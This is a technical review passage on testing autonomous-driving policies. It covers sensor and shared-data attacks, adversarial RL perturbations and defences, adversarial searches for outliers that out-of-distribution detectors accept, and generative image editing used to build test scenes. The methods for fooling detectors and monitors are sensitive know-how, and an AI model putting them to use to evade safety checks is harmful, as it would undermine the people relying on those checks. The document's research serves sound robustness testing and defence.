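An adversary can interfere with the sensor itself by sending it false signals. Sound can disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference can add coloured strips to it. The adversary needs equipment that can send signals to the sensor, but doesn't need access to the software.

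In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of interference in CARLA, along with a digital attack that adds faint traces of objects that are not there. They tested two policies trained by imitation learning, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route. They altered the camera images but no other sensor input. The table gives CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

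| Change to the images | Frames altered | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| False objects, smaller limit | all | 23.4 | 70 |
| False objects, smaller limit | every 4th | 1.1 | 70 |
| False objects, smaller limit | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Strong interference | all | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
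| Strong interference | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Altering every 11th frame affects about two frames a second. With blur at that rate, TransFuser finished the route but hit two vehicles, which gives the score of 36. Continuous blur was far worse for both policies.

The other rows follow no clear order. Interference on every fourth frame did not lower TransFuser's score, but less frequent interference removed most of it. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a distortion covers something important at the time. With only one route, chance could explain much of the difference between rows. InterFuser's scores are also hard to compare with its baseline, because its cautious safety controller made it run out of time even without an attack.

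When vehicles share lidar data, a participant can also attack another vehicle by sending it false data, without touching its sensors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests this attack in closed-loop CARLA simulations. False data caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and slowed the car by 11.7 km/h on average within a second. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, false data about its position delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision then fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. A purpose-built detector raised an alarm in all 22 runs, but every run contained an attack, so this result does not measure false alarms.

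### A multi-step adversary on a left turn

Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL, trains an RL policy against an adversary that plans ahead. The task is a left turn across traffic in SUMO, a simulator of vehicle movements. The policy receives the car's speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles, but no camera images. It chooses an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s².

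The adversary is also an RL policy. At each step, it picks a target acceleration for the car, then alters the car's observation, within ε, to make the car choose it. It receives a reward only when the car collides. Because it maximises future reward, it can combine several changes that are harmless alone but together lead to a crash. Many earlier adversaries maximised the disturbance at a single step, or tried to lower the car's total reward, which may only slow the car down.

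Two constraints shape the driving policy, and the Lagrangian method enforces them:

- When the observation is true, the chosen action must have a low expected collision cost according to the adversary's own critic. This keeps training under attack from spoiling ordinary driving.
- The actions chosen on the true and altered observations must stay close, as measured by their average squared difference.

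The table shows the percentage success and collision rates over 200 test episodes. SAC is soft actor-critic, FNI is another safe RL method, and DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 41.3 / 58.7 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1.0 / 99.0 |
| SAC | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.6 | 35.4 / 64.6 | 6.5 / 93.5 |
| SAC with Lagrangian | 100 / 0 | 98.5 / 1.4 | 16.8 / 83.3 | 4.8 / 92.3 |
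| FNI | 100 / 0 | 90.4 / 9.6 | 50.3 / 49.8 | 7.0 / 93.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 / 1.5 | 97.4 / 2.5 | 57.3 / 42.8 | 68.2 / 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 100 / 0 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 74.5 / 25.5 | 87.2 / 12.8 |

The policies' perfect scores without an attack did not predict their performance under one. Adding a cost constraint to SAC did not help, and at ε = 0.03 the constrained version collided more often than plain SAC. IGCARL was clearly the best at the two larger values of ε, although it still crashed on about one turn in eight at ε = 0.05. The paper's headline improvement of 27.9% is relative to DARRL's success rate, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points.

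IGCARL's success rate rose when the limit increased from 0.03 to 0.05. A larger limit includes every change that the smaller one allows, so a perfect adversary would do at least as much harm to the same policy. Either the researchers trained a different policy for each limit, or the adversary missed changes that would have done more harm. The table therefore shows performance against one adversary and does not establish worst-case performance.

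The limits may also be larger than they look. If the input scales 200 metres to 1, for example, ε = 0.05 permits an error of 10 metres in another vehicle's position.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of steps at which the adversary may act, so the adversary must save its changes for critical moments. Such attacks produce little training data, so the driving policy stores normal and attacked experience separately and learns from both. In the default setting, the policy collided in 3.67% of runs, 46.1% less than the comparison methods.

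### Why tests must measure cost as well as reward

A policy under attack can become dangerous without losing reward, so monitoring reward alone can miss the danger. Liu and colleagues trained policies with a Lagrangian form of PPO on six simulated robot tasks. In one, a small wheeled robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. Without an attack, its reward was 561 and its cost was 0.16. When an adversary altered its observations to maximise reward, the reward rose 11% to 625 and the cost rose to 184.

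This is because the best permitted policy earns the most reward of any policy within the cost limit, so any policy that earns more must break the limit. False observations that raise the best permitted policy's reward therefore make the robot behave like a policy that breaks the limit.

An adversary that disturbed the robots' actions as much as possible lowered their reward but barely raised their cost, probably because a robot that performs its task badly also stays away from danger. Testing with that adversary alone would make the policies look safer than they are.

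Training on random noise did not help the wheeled robot, whose cost under attack was still 184. Training against an adversary that maximises cost kept the robot's cost under attack at 0.02 or less, but reduced its reward in normal conditions by 10%. On a task where the same robot drives in circles, the reduction was 40%.

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from one false observation. It can raise the expected future cost by at most

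2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ)),

where L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, p is the highest probability that any action leads straight into an unsafe state, C is the largest cost per step and γ is the discount rate. A smoother policy that keeps its distance from danger is therefore harder to attack. As a guarantee, the bound can be very loose. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an increase of at least 9.9, which is useless if the limit is 0.02.

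### Perturbations linked over time

An adversary limited only by ε can change its false signal abruptly from one step to the next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study perturbations that build up gradually. If p_t is the change at step t, the adversary must satisfy

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖.

The permitted step grows as the perturbations continue, at a rate set by α.

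The TCRL method trains a network to estimate the highest cost an adversary could inflict, without training an adversary. It also uses two constraints that make successive rewards less correlated and stop their distribution from changing abruptly, so that patterns in the rewards are harder to exploit.

In the tasks, a simulated ball and a simulated car each circle a track or run between boundaries, with no traffic, lanes or camera images. The table compares the average costs under attack for TCRL and for a policy trained against a cost-maximising adversary, the defence that Liu and colleagues proposed.

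| Task | Earlier defence, cost-maximising attack | Earlier defence, linked attack | TCRL, cost-maximising attack | TCRL, linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car, run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

In all four tasks, the earlier defence had the lower cost under the attack it trained against, and TCRL had the lower cost under linked attacks. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially for the car.

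The linked adversary was supposed to lower reward and raise cost, but TCRL's reward was higher under this attack than without it in every task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's cautious behaviour in normal conditions. The higher reward also suggests that the adversary was far from the worst possible one for this policy.

### Why robustness to one change may not carry over

A policy that stayed safe under the worst possible change within a limit would also be safe under every other change within that limit, including random noise. Adversarial training does not guarantee this because its adversary only approximates the worst case. A policy that seems steady can also fail. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the RL algorithm TD3 had the steadiest actions of the comparison methods under small changes at single moments, but it completed only 5% of turns against the multi-step adversary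 at ε = 0.05.

A defence designed for one kind of limit on input changes can fail completely under another. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) cites a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, for a simple classification task, robustness to changes limited at each input value does not carry over to changes limited in total, or to rotations and shifts of the image. Robustness to either of these does not carry over to the first type either. In experiments with image classifiers, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against one type of change sometimes made a network less robust to another.

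Fog usually changes pixels by far more than adversarial training allows for. For example, blending 60% of a dark pixel at level 50 with 40% of a pale grey fog at level 200 raises the pixel to level 110. That is a change of 60 levels, compared with a typical training limit of 8.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) measures how well such training transfers to corrupted images, using a classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Accuracy on corrupted images was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at a limit of 8 levels, and 82.7% at a limit of one level. A small limit can therefore improve average accuracy, but accuracy on fog and altered contrast fell below that of ordinary training. On larger photographs, the average gain was less than one percentage point.

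Robustness to one kind of attack sometimes carries over to another. Wei and colleagues trained their driving policy against occasional attacks, and under continuous attacks it matched the best earlier method's success rate with about 27% fewer collisions. But researchers have to test each case, since success against one adversary does not show that a policy will withstand another.

### Searching for the outlier a detector accepts

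An adversary can also target the OOD detector, by looking for an outlier that it scores as familiar. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, turned this search into a test. A generator g converts a short list of settings z into an image, and f is the detector's unfamiliarity score. The search looks for

z* = the z that minimises f(g(z)).

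If every image the generator can produce is an outlier, g(z*) is the one that the detector accepts most confidently.

In one version, the settings rotate, shift, scale and skew an existing outlier, and in another they change its colours. A third uses a generative network with 64 settings to create new images. The program changes the settings at random and tends to keep changes that lower the detector's score, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It needs only this score, not the detector's weights.

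The familiar images were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were photographs of house numbers. The first column of scores in the table gives the ordinary AUROC, and the others give the AUROC for outliers chosen by the search.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift and scale | Colour | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
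| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The five detectors score almost the same on the ordinary test, but their worst-case scores differ greatly. ATOM, which is trained on adversarial examples, withstood small pixel changes but did poorly on generated images. CSI was the most robust to generated house numbers but scored only 0.484 on generated faces. The search also found a generated house number that SNGP rated as more familiar than all 10,000 real in-distribution images.

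These scores do not show how often a detector would fail by chance, because the search selects the hardest images. They matter most when someone might choose the input or when a rare miss could do serious harm. Yoon and colleagues also found that Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work differently, could detect each other's worst cases. Using both might help, although an adversary who knew this could search for an image that both accept.

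Driving images show a similar contrast between obvious and subtle changes. When Sahu and colleagues applied an OOD method to their altered CARLA images, it identified every blurred image but gave almost all the clean images the same label as those with false objects or interference. Their own detector, which compares overlapping cameras and successive frames, classified every test image correctly. However, it had trained on labelled examples of the same three attacks, and they did not test it against an adversary that knew how it worked.

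A guarantee on false alarms does not protect against such an adversary. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test, unrelated to driving, that moves each outlier part of the way towards the nearest normal example. The detector caught 61.5% of outliers when they were not moved, 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way, and 0.4% when they were moved three-quarters of the way, while its average false alarm rate stayed between 4% and 6%. An input moved three-quarters of the way may hardly count as an outlier, so the drop after a quarter is stronger evidence.

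Mittag and colleagues warn that developers may tune new detectors to a public set of faults, and recommend testing on types of fault not used in development. A worst-case search finds only outliers that its generator can produce. Testing on rotated house numbers does not show whether a car's monitor would accept a foggy junction, so a driving test needs a generator that produces realistic road scenes.

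## How image-to-image translation makes test outliers

Image-to-image translation is one way to make test outliers. A generative model takes a frame from a recording or a simulator and changes its appearance, for example from sun to snow, while keeping its content. If the road keeps its shape, the correct steering should stay about the same, so the tester doesn't need to label the new images.

Translation also supplies conditions that simulators lack. The Udacity simulator offers a few times of day and three kinds of weather, and CARLA cannot render snow, according to *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025). Programming a new condition into a simulator takes skilled work, whereas a translation model can learn it from example images or produce it from a written description.

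Suppose a tester has a sunny frame of a road that bends gently left, where the correct steering is 5° left, and wants an image of the same road in snow. Methods for making this image differ in the examples they need and in how they keep the road's shape and position unchanged.

### Learning from matched pairs

The translator pix2pix learns from pairs of images that show the same scene in both styles. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns the sunny frame x into a snowy one, G(x). The discriminator receives either G(x) or a real snowy photograph y of the same spot, and learns to tell them apart. The generator's loss is

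adversarial loss + λ · average of |y − G(x)|.

As Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) explain in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, the adversarial loss pushes the generator towards realistic images, and the second term keeps it accurate pixel by pixel. If the generator straightened the bend in the example, thousands of pixels would no longer match the real snowy photograph, and the second term would rise.

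Matched pairs are hard to photograph because the same cars would have to be in the same places on a sunny day and a snowy one. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* gets them from the CARLA simulator. Its program logs the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in clear weather, then replays the scene in fog, in rain or at night.

Photographs can also be paired with segmentation masks, which label each pixel as road, car, sky and so on. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, trained a high-resolution version of pix2pix on masks and photographs of European cities. When they gave it masks from a simulator whose streets look American, the output kept the simulator's street layout but had European buildings. They used these images to test a network that labels pixels, not a driving policy.

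### Learning without pairs

CycleGAN needs only a collection of sunny images and a separate collection of snowy ones. One generator, G, turns sunny images into snowy ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Each has its own discriminator.

With adversarial losses alone, G could answer every sunny frame with the same convincing snowy road, bending right. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss:

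‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖.

The first term measures how far the sunny frame x is from the result of translating it to snow with G and back with F. If G replaced the left bend with a standard right bend, F could not recover the original, and the loss would be high. But the loss checks only the round trip, so if G moved the road ten pixels to the right and F moved it ten pixels back, the loss would not rise.

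UNIT assumes that two images of one scene in different weather share the same latent code. Encoders E₁ and E₂ compress sunny and snowy images into this code, and generators G₁ and G₂ rebuild sunny and snowy images from it. To make the sunny frame x snowy, UNIT encodes it with E₁ and decodes the result with G₂, which gives G₂(E₁(x)). Training combines adversarial, cycle-consistency and variational autoencoder losses. A successor, MUNIT, splits the code into content and style. The content code would hold the bend and the trees, and different style codes would produce different kinds of snow.

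An unpaired image translator learns every systematic difference between its two image collections, including those the tester doesn't want. For example, the test method DeepRoad learned to generate heavy snow from 1,000 frames of one YouTube video, so its snowy images may also reproduce that video's morning light and camera colours.

### Editing with diffusion models

A diffusion model trains by adding noise to images and learning to remove it step by step, and a text prompt can guide the removal. Large pretrained models already connect the word "snow" with images of snow, so the tester needs no snowy driving data. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to edit a frame with such models.

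In instruction editing, the model receives the frame and a command such as "change season to winter". One setting controls how closely the output follows the command, and the road may change shape if it is too high. Another controls how closely the output matches the original frame. Setting this too high may leave the weather almost unchanged.

For inpainting, the simulator provides a mask that marks the road. The model repaints everything else, so the bend in the road cannot move. In the snowy example, the trees and verges would turn white while the asphalt stayed dry and grey.

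Inpainting with refinement then adds noise to the whole picture and removes it, guided by a map of the edges in the original frame. This can blend the road into its new surroundings but may slightly change the road's shape.

Snow is a further problem because a slippery road may require different steering. Baresi and colleagues therefore excluded snow and rain from their tests. They kept "winter", although a model asked for a winter scene may well add snow.

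### DeepRoad and its consistency rule

Software testers often check a program without knowing the right answer to any single input. For instance, a program for the sine function should give opposite results for x and −x, whatever x is. They call this metamorphic testing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, applied it to driving with translated images. Their rule is that steering should barely change with the weather, and they count the frames that break it:

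number of frames i with |steering(i) − steering(τ(i))| > ε,

where τ(i) is the translated frame and ε is the permitted difference. If a policy steers 5° left in the sunny example and 12° right in the snowy version, the difference is 17°. That counts as inconsistent when ε is 10° but not when it is 20°.

Zhang and colleagues used UNIT to translate two sunny highway recordings, with 20,826 frames in total. They ran open-loop tests on three Udacity competition models that had learned to imitate human steering.

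| Model and weather | More than 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent, although the other two had ranked above it in the competition. The counts also depend heavily on the limit ε. Chauffeur's count in snow falls by 87% when ε rises from 10° to 40°.

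Autumn's count in rain is the same at every limit, so whenever its steering changed by more than 10°, it changed by more than 40°. This looks like a complete breakdown rather than a gradual effect of the weather. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is unreliable because it has no memory of earlier frames. The translation could also be responsible, because Autumn steers from optical flow and UNIT translates each frame separately. If the rain texture jumps from one frame to the next, Autumn may treat the jump as motion.

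The rule compares a policy only with itself, so a policy that always steered straight would score perfectly, and one that was equally wrong in sun and snow would pass. An open-loop count also can't show whether a car would have left the road.

Testers still use metamorphic rules with newer generators. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) edits the Udacity recordings from the SelfOracle study with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, then tests the imitation-trained policy DAVE-2. It sets the edit strength to 0.2, a low value that helps preserve the road but limits how much the weather can change.

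### Nine edited domains in a closed loop

Baresi and colleagues put the translator inside the Udacity simulator. At each step, the simulator renders a camera image, the translator changes it, and the policy uses the changed image to steer. The simulator then moves the car using its own physics.

They defined 52 conditions, or domains, that should leave the correct steering unchanged. These covered weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. To rank them, they trained a variational autoencoder on the policies' training images and measured its reconstruction error on 2,000 edited images per domain and editing strategy. They then chose nine domains whose group was the same under all three strategies:

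- familiar: sunny, summer and afternoon
- in between: autumn, desert and winter
- unfamiliar: dust storm, forest and night

Four lane-keeping policies trained by imitation drove 2,000 steps in each domain. Three were convolutional networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), and one was a vision transformer. The table shows their total collisions and lane departures, and each count covers 12 runs.

| Editing strategy | Failures, familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | Reconstruction error, familiar to unfamiliar |
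|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 0.074 to 0.218 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 0.067 to 0.078 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 0.070 to 0.082 |

Failures generally increased as domains became less familiar, but the familiarity labels rank domains only within a single editing strategy. An inpainted dust storm, forest or night had about the same average error as a "familiar" scene made by instruction-editing. Reporting only the domain's name therefore leaves out most of what determines how hard the test is.

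The 600 failures with edited images are about 19 times the 31 in the simulator's own conditions. This ratio overstates the difference, because each policy drove 27 runs with edited images and probably far fewer in the simulator's handful of conditions. A fairer measure is the share of the track where failures occurred, which reached 87.5% in the worst group of edited domains and 17.5% in the simulator's own conditions.

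The editing strategy also changed which policy looked robust. Under instruction-editing, the transformer failed 49 times, while the convolutional networks each failed between 104 and 151 times. Under inpainting with refinement, the transformer failed 46 times, more than any other policy. Its total of 128 failures is almost the same as the totals for DAVE-2 and Chauffeur.

In a smaller test in CARLA, Baresi and colleagues edited the three camera views of InterFuser, a driving system that learned by imitation and also uses lidar. With the edited images, InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles; with unedited images, it did neither. Again, the edited images covered nine domains and the baseline only one. A validity check confirmed that the traffic lights kept their shape and position, but it would not have detected a change in colour, so some of the 25 red lights may no longer have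 looked red.

### Speed and flicker

Editing images with diffusion models is slow, and the Udacity simulator had to pause for every image. Running 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without editing, 53 with inpainting, 74 with refinement and 77 with instruction-editing. Instruction-editing was the fastest per image, at 0.9 seconds, but about half of its images failed the validity check and had to be made again.

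Diffusion models also generate each frame separately, so a tree may become a house in the next frame and then a tree again. A real snowy road doesn't flicker, so a policy or detector that compares successive frames could react to the flicker. The optical-flow detector of Feng and colleagues, for example, would probably flag it as unusual motion.

Baresi and colleagues addressed both problems with distillation. For each domain and strategy, they trained a CycleGAN on 2,000 pairs of images to copy the diffusion model's edits. The CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds per image, and a full run took 16.0 minutes, 2% longer than without editing. In CARLA, where it had to edit three larger images, editing made runs 20% longer. Each CycleGAN took at least four hours of GPU time to train.

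A trained CycleGAN should give similar outputs for similar inputs, which reduces flicker. But it translates each frame separately, so some flicker may remain.

### Checking that the road has not moved

Before the policy receives an edited image, a separate network labels the road pixels in both the original and the edited image. If the two road shapes have a similarity below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program rejects the edit. This check rejected about 48% of images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement, and less than 1% from inpainting.

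To test this check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the check had accepted. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs. The check had wrongly accepted 3 of these, which gives the paper's error rate of 3%. But a tester uses only accepted images, and 3 of the 51 accepted pairs with a clear verdict is about 6%. The check missed 3 of the 23 pairs in which people agreed that the road had changed.

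The check treats the road as one solid shape, so a centre line could move or disappear without affecting the score. In *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025), which used a small-scale test track, the model added lane markings to the road when it translated real images into the style of a simulator. A lane-keeping policy that followed an invented line would fail the test, even though it had responded correctly to the image.

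Image-editing models can also add objects that weren't in the original image. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) shows hallucinations in CARLA scenes and real photographs edited to depict rain, fog and night, along with corrected versions. An added car beside the road would not change the road's shape. If the car appeared in the lane, the policy should brake, but the consistency rule might count braking as an error.

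*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists poor results on under-represented data among the common limitations. This is a particular problem for test outliers, because conditions a policy has rarely encountered may also be rare in the generator's training data.

### Which quality measure predicts the effect on driving

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested whether standard measures of image quality show how a translated image will affect a driving system. They translated simulated images into realistic ones with pix2pix and CycleGAN, saving each translator at three stages of training. DAVE-2, trained by imitation, predicted steering for a model car, and the object detection network YOLOv3 looked for vehicles in street scenes. Each simulated image had a matching real photograph.

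The Fréchet inception distance (FID), one of the 13 measures, compares whole collections. A pretrained network extracts features from each image, and the program summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A low FID means the two collections have similar features on average, so a tester cannot use it to check whether the road moved in a particular frame. Other measures compare an image with its real counterpart, for example by averaging the squared difference between pixels.

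Lambertenghi and Stocco also tried a segmentation score that counts only differences in the part of the image that matters for the task, which is the road for DAVE-2 and vehicles for YOLOv3. The validity check in the Udacity study uses the road version. The table shows how two measures correlate with the network's error over the three stages of training. A useful measure should correlate positively, because worse images should lead to larger errors.

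| Measure and network | CycleGAN | pix2pix |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference, DAVE-2 | 0.34 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Road difference, DAVE-2 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Pixel difference, YOLOv3 | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 |
| Vehicle difference, YOLOv3 | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 |

The pixel difference predicted error for only one of the four combinations, and for YOLOv3 with pix2pix the correlation had the wrong sign. The task-specific score correlated positively with error in all four. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in error, so the score can filter out bad images without guaranteeing that the rest are good. The steering results are based on only 197 image pairs, which the researchers matched by hand.

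### Removing the simulator's own look

For a policy trained on photographs, every simulator image may be an outlier, even in clear weather. If a tester adds snow to such an image, it differs from the training data in both style and weather. Some researchers therefore translate simulator images into the style of the training data before they test other shifts.

Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, compared three translators for this purpose: CycleGAN, neural style transfer, and their own method, SAEVAE. Neural style transfer adjusts each image step by step until its textures match those of a chosen example. SAEVAE is an autoencoder that learns to keep an image's content while making the image easy for a second autoencoder, trained on the target images, to reproduce.

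Four policies trained by imitation on images of a Udacity track drove 100 random roads in the BeamNG simulator. The Udacity images stood in for real photographs, so this part of the study compares two simulators. The table shows the average number of times per road that at least half of the car left the lane.

| Policy | No translator | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
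| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| DAVE-2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

SAEVAE reduced lane departures by 24–40%. The paper's headline figure of up to 80% matches a different measure, the car's average distance from the lane edge. SAEVAE lengthened the simulation by 8%, CycleGAN lengthened it by 40%, and style transfer made it ten times longer.

The DAVE-2 result shows again that unfamiliar images are not always dangerous. Amini and Nejati measured the share of simulator images that produced unusual internal features in each policy. For DAVE-2, CycleGAN lowered that share by 96 percentage points, but the car left the lane just as often.

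*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a policy trained on recordings from a real miniature car in a simulated copy of the car's track. The policy's average distance from the route fell from 28.0 to 13.1 centimetres when a translator made the simulated images look real. The difference in appearance therefore seems to account for more than half of the original error. The translator was a simple one, trained only to minimise the pixel difference on 2,559 matched pairs of images, but it did better than pix2pix and another GAN.

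### Separating the weather from the generator

When a policy fails on a frame translated to look snowy, or a detector flags it, the cause may be the snow or traces left by the generator. Several results suggest that these traces contribute substantially.

Baresi and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of the edited images. Instruction-editing was rated least realistic, and it caused 411 of the 600 failures. The researchers acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the policies, but instruction-editing also changed the scenes most, so the effects of realism and difficulty are hard to separate. The "familiar" domains give clearer evidence that editing itself can cause failures. Editing a daytime image to look sunny should barely affect a policy trained in sunshine, but the sunny, summer and afternoon edits still led to 69 failures in 36 runs.

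*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the generator's effect separately. Its model generates short driving videos from a road map, the positions of other road users, the weather and the time of day. It can recreate a recorded scene in its original conditions or change only the weather. The researchers then gave a planner trained by imitation nine frames of the same scene in both real and generated form.

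For each scene, they sampled ten planned paths from the real video and ten from the generated one, and measured the distance between the two sets. They then randomly split the 20 paths into two new sets 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these splits gave a larger distance, the scene failed the test, and they concluded that the planner had responded differently to the generated video. With a perfect generator, about 95% of scenes would pass.

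| Video | Average path error | Scenes that pass | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.755 | – | – |
| Generated, same conditions | 0.859 | 69.6% | 40 |
| Generated, no positions of road users | 1.122 | 55.3% | 39 |
| Generated, rain | 0.874 | 69.3% | 151 |
| Generated, night | 0.876 | 67.7% | 493 |

Path error rose by 0.119 from real video to generated rain, but recreating the scene without changing the weather raised it by 0.105, so the generator accounts for almost nine-tenths of the increase. A tester who compared only real video with generated rain (the first and fourth rows) would attribute nearly all of the increase to rain. The videos were only 128 pixels on each side, so a better generator might have a smaller effect. The test was also open-loop.

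The last column gives the Fréchet video distance, which extends FID to video. It hardly changed when the generator no longer received the positions of the other vehicles, although the planner's errors grew sharply. It was much higher for night than for the original conditions, mainly because night scenes were rare in the comparison data.

Detectors can also react to the generator that produced an image. Amini and Nejati trained a variational autoencoder on real street photographs and compared its reconstruction errors on real and simulated images. Their measure of separation, which is equivalent to AUROC, was 0.78 for the simulator's images and rose to 1 after CycleGAN translated them to look real, although the weather stayed the same. A detector based on such errors could therefore get a perfect score on CycleGAN's snowy images by reacting to CycleGAN's changes rather than to the snow. Images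 from SAEVAE scored 0.51, close to chance, but SAEVAE is trained to minimise the same kind of error, so this test favours it.

Other evidence suggests that translated weather shares some features with weather from other sources. When Baresi and colleagues trained their policies further on edited images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average and by up to 82% in fog. Some of that gain may come from the extra training alone. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes a study in which generated bad-weather scenes helped networks detect objects in real bad weather, while simple overlays of rain or fog helped little or made detection worse.

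A tester can easily measure the generator's effect by including a neutral translation, such as sunny to sunny. In the running example, the tester would compare the snowy frame with a sunny frame from the same generator instead of with the original frame. If a detector flags 90% of the snowy frames and 80% of the neutral ones, it is mostly responding to the generator rather than the snow.

### Translating an image there and back

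Translation could also be used to detect outliers. In *Experiments on Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving by Forward-Backward Style Transfers*, Bogdoll, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned street photographs into paintings in the style of Van Gogh and other artists, then translated them back. They expected this to preserve ordinary roads and cars but distort unfamiliar objects, such as animals or lost cargo. The difference between the original and final images would then show where those objects were.

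CycleGAN returned images close to the originals and did not distort the unfamiliar objects. Neural style transfer produced large differences across the whole image, but they were no larger at the objects. The researchers judged only example images and did not measure detection rates, because the examples already contradicted their hypothesis.

Capable autoencoders have the same weakness, though it is mildly useful to testers. If a deer stands on the sunny road in the example, a translator trained without images of deer may still reproduce it in the snowy image.

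### Generated video in closed-loop tests

Newer generators, called world models, produce the whole camera view from earlier images and the car's planned motion, so the policy can leave the recorded route. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses a diffusion model to turn simulated traffic into camera images for UniAD and VAD, two planners trained by imitation, in a loop that runs twice a second. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates seven camera views four times a second on two graphics processors. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 7.5 metres between images in the first system and 3.75 metres in the second. Both gaps are too long for a realistic test of an alarm that needs several unfamiliar frames in a row.

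*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives the most detailed closed-loop results. It compares its world model with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings, on 501 scenes of 20 seconds each. Four policies drove in both. One was a planner built from OmniDreams, and the other three were versions of Alpamayo 1.5, a camera-based driving model, that used four cameras, two cameras and one camera.

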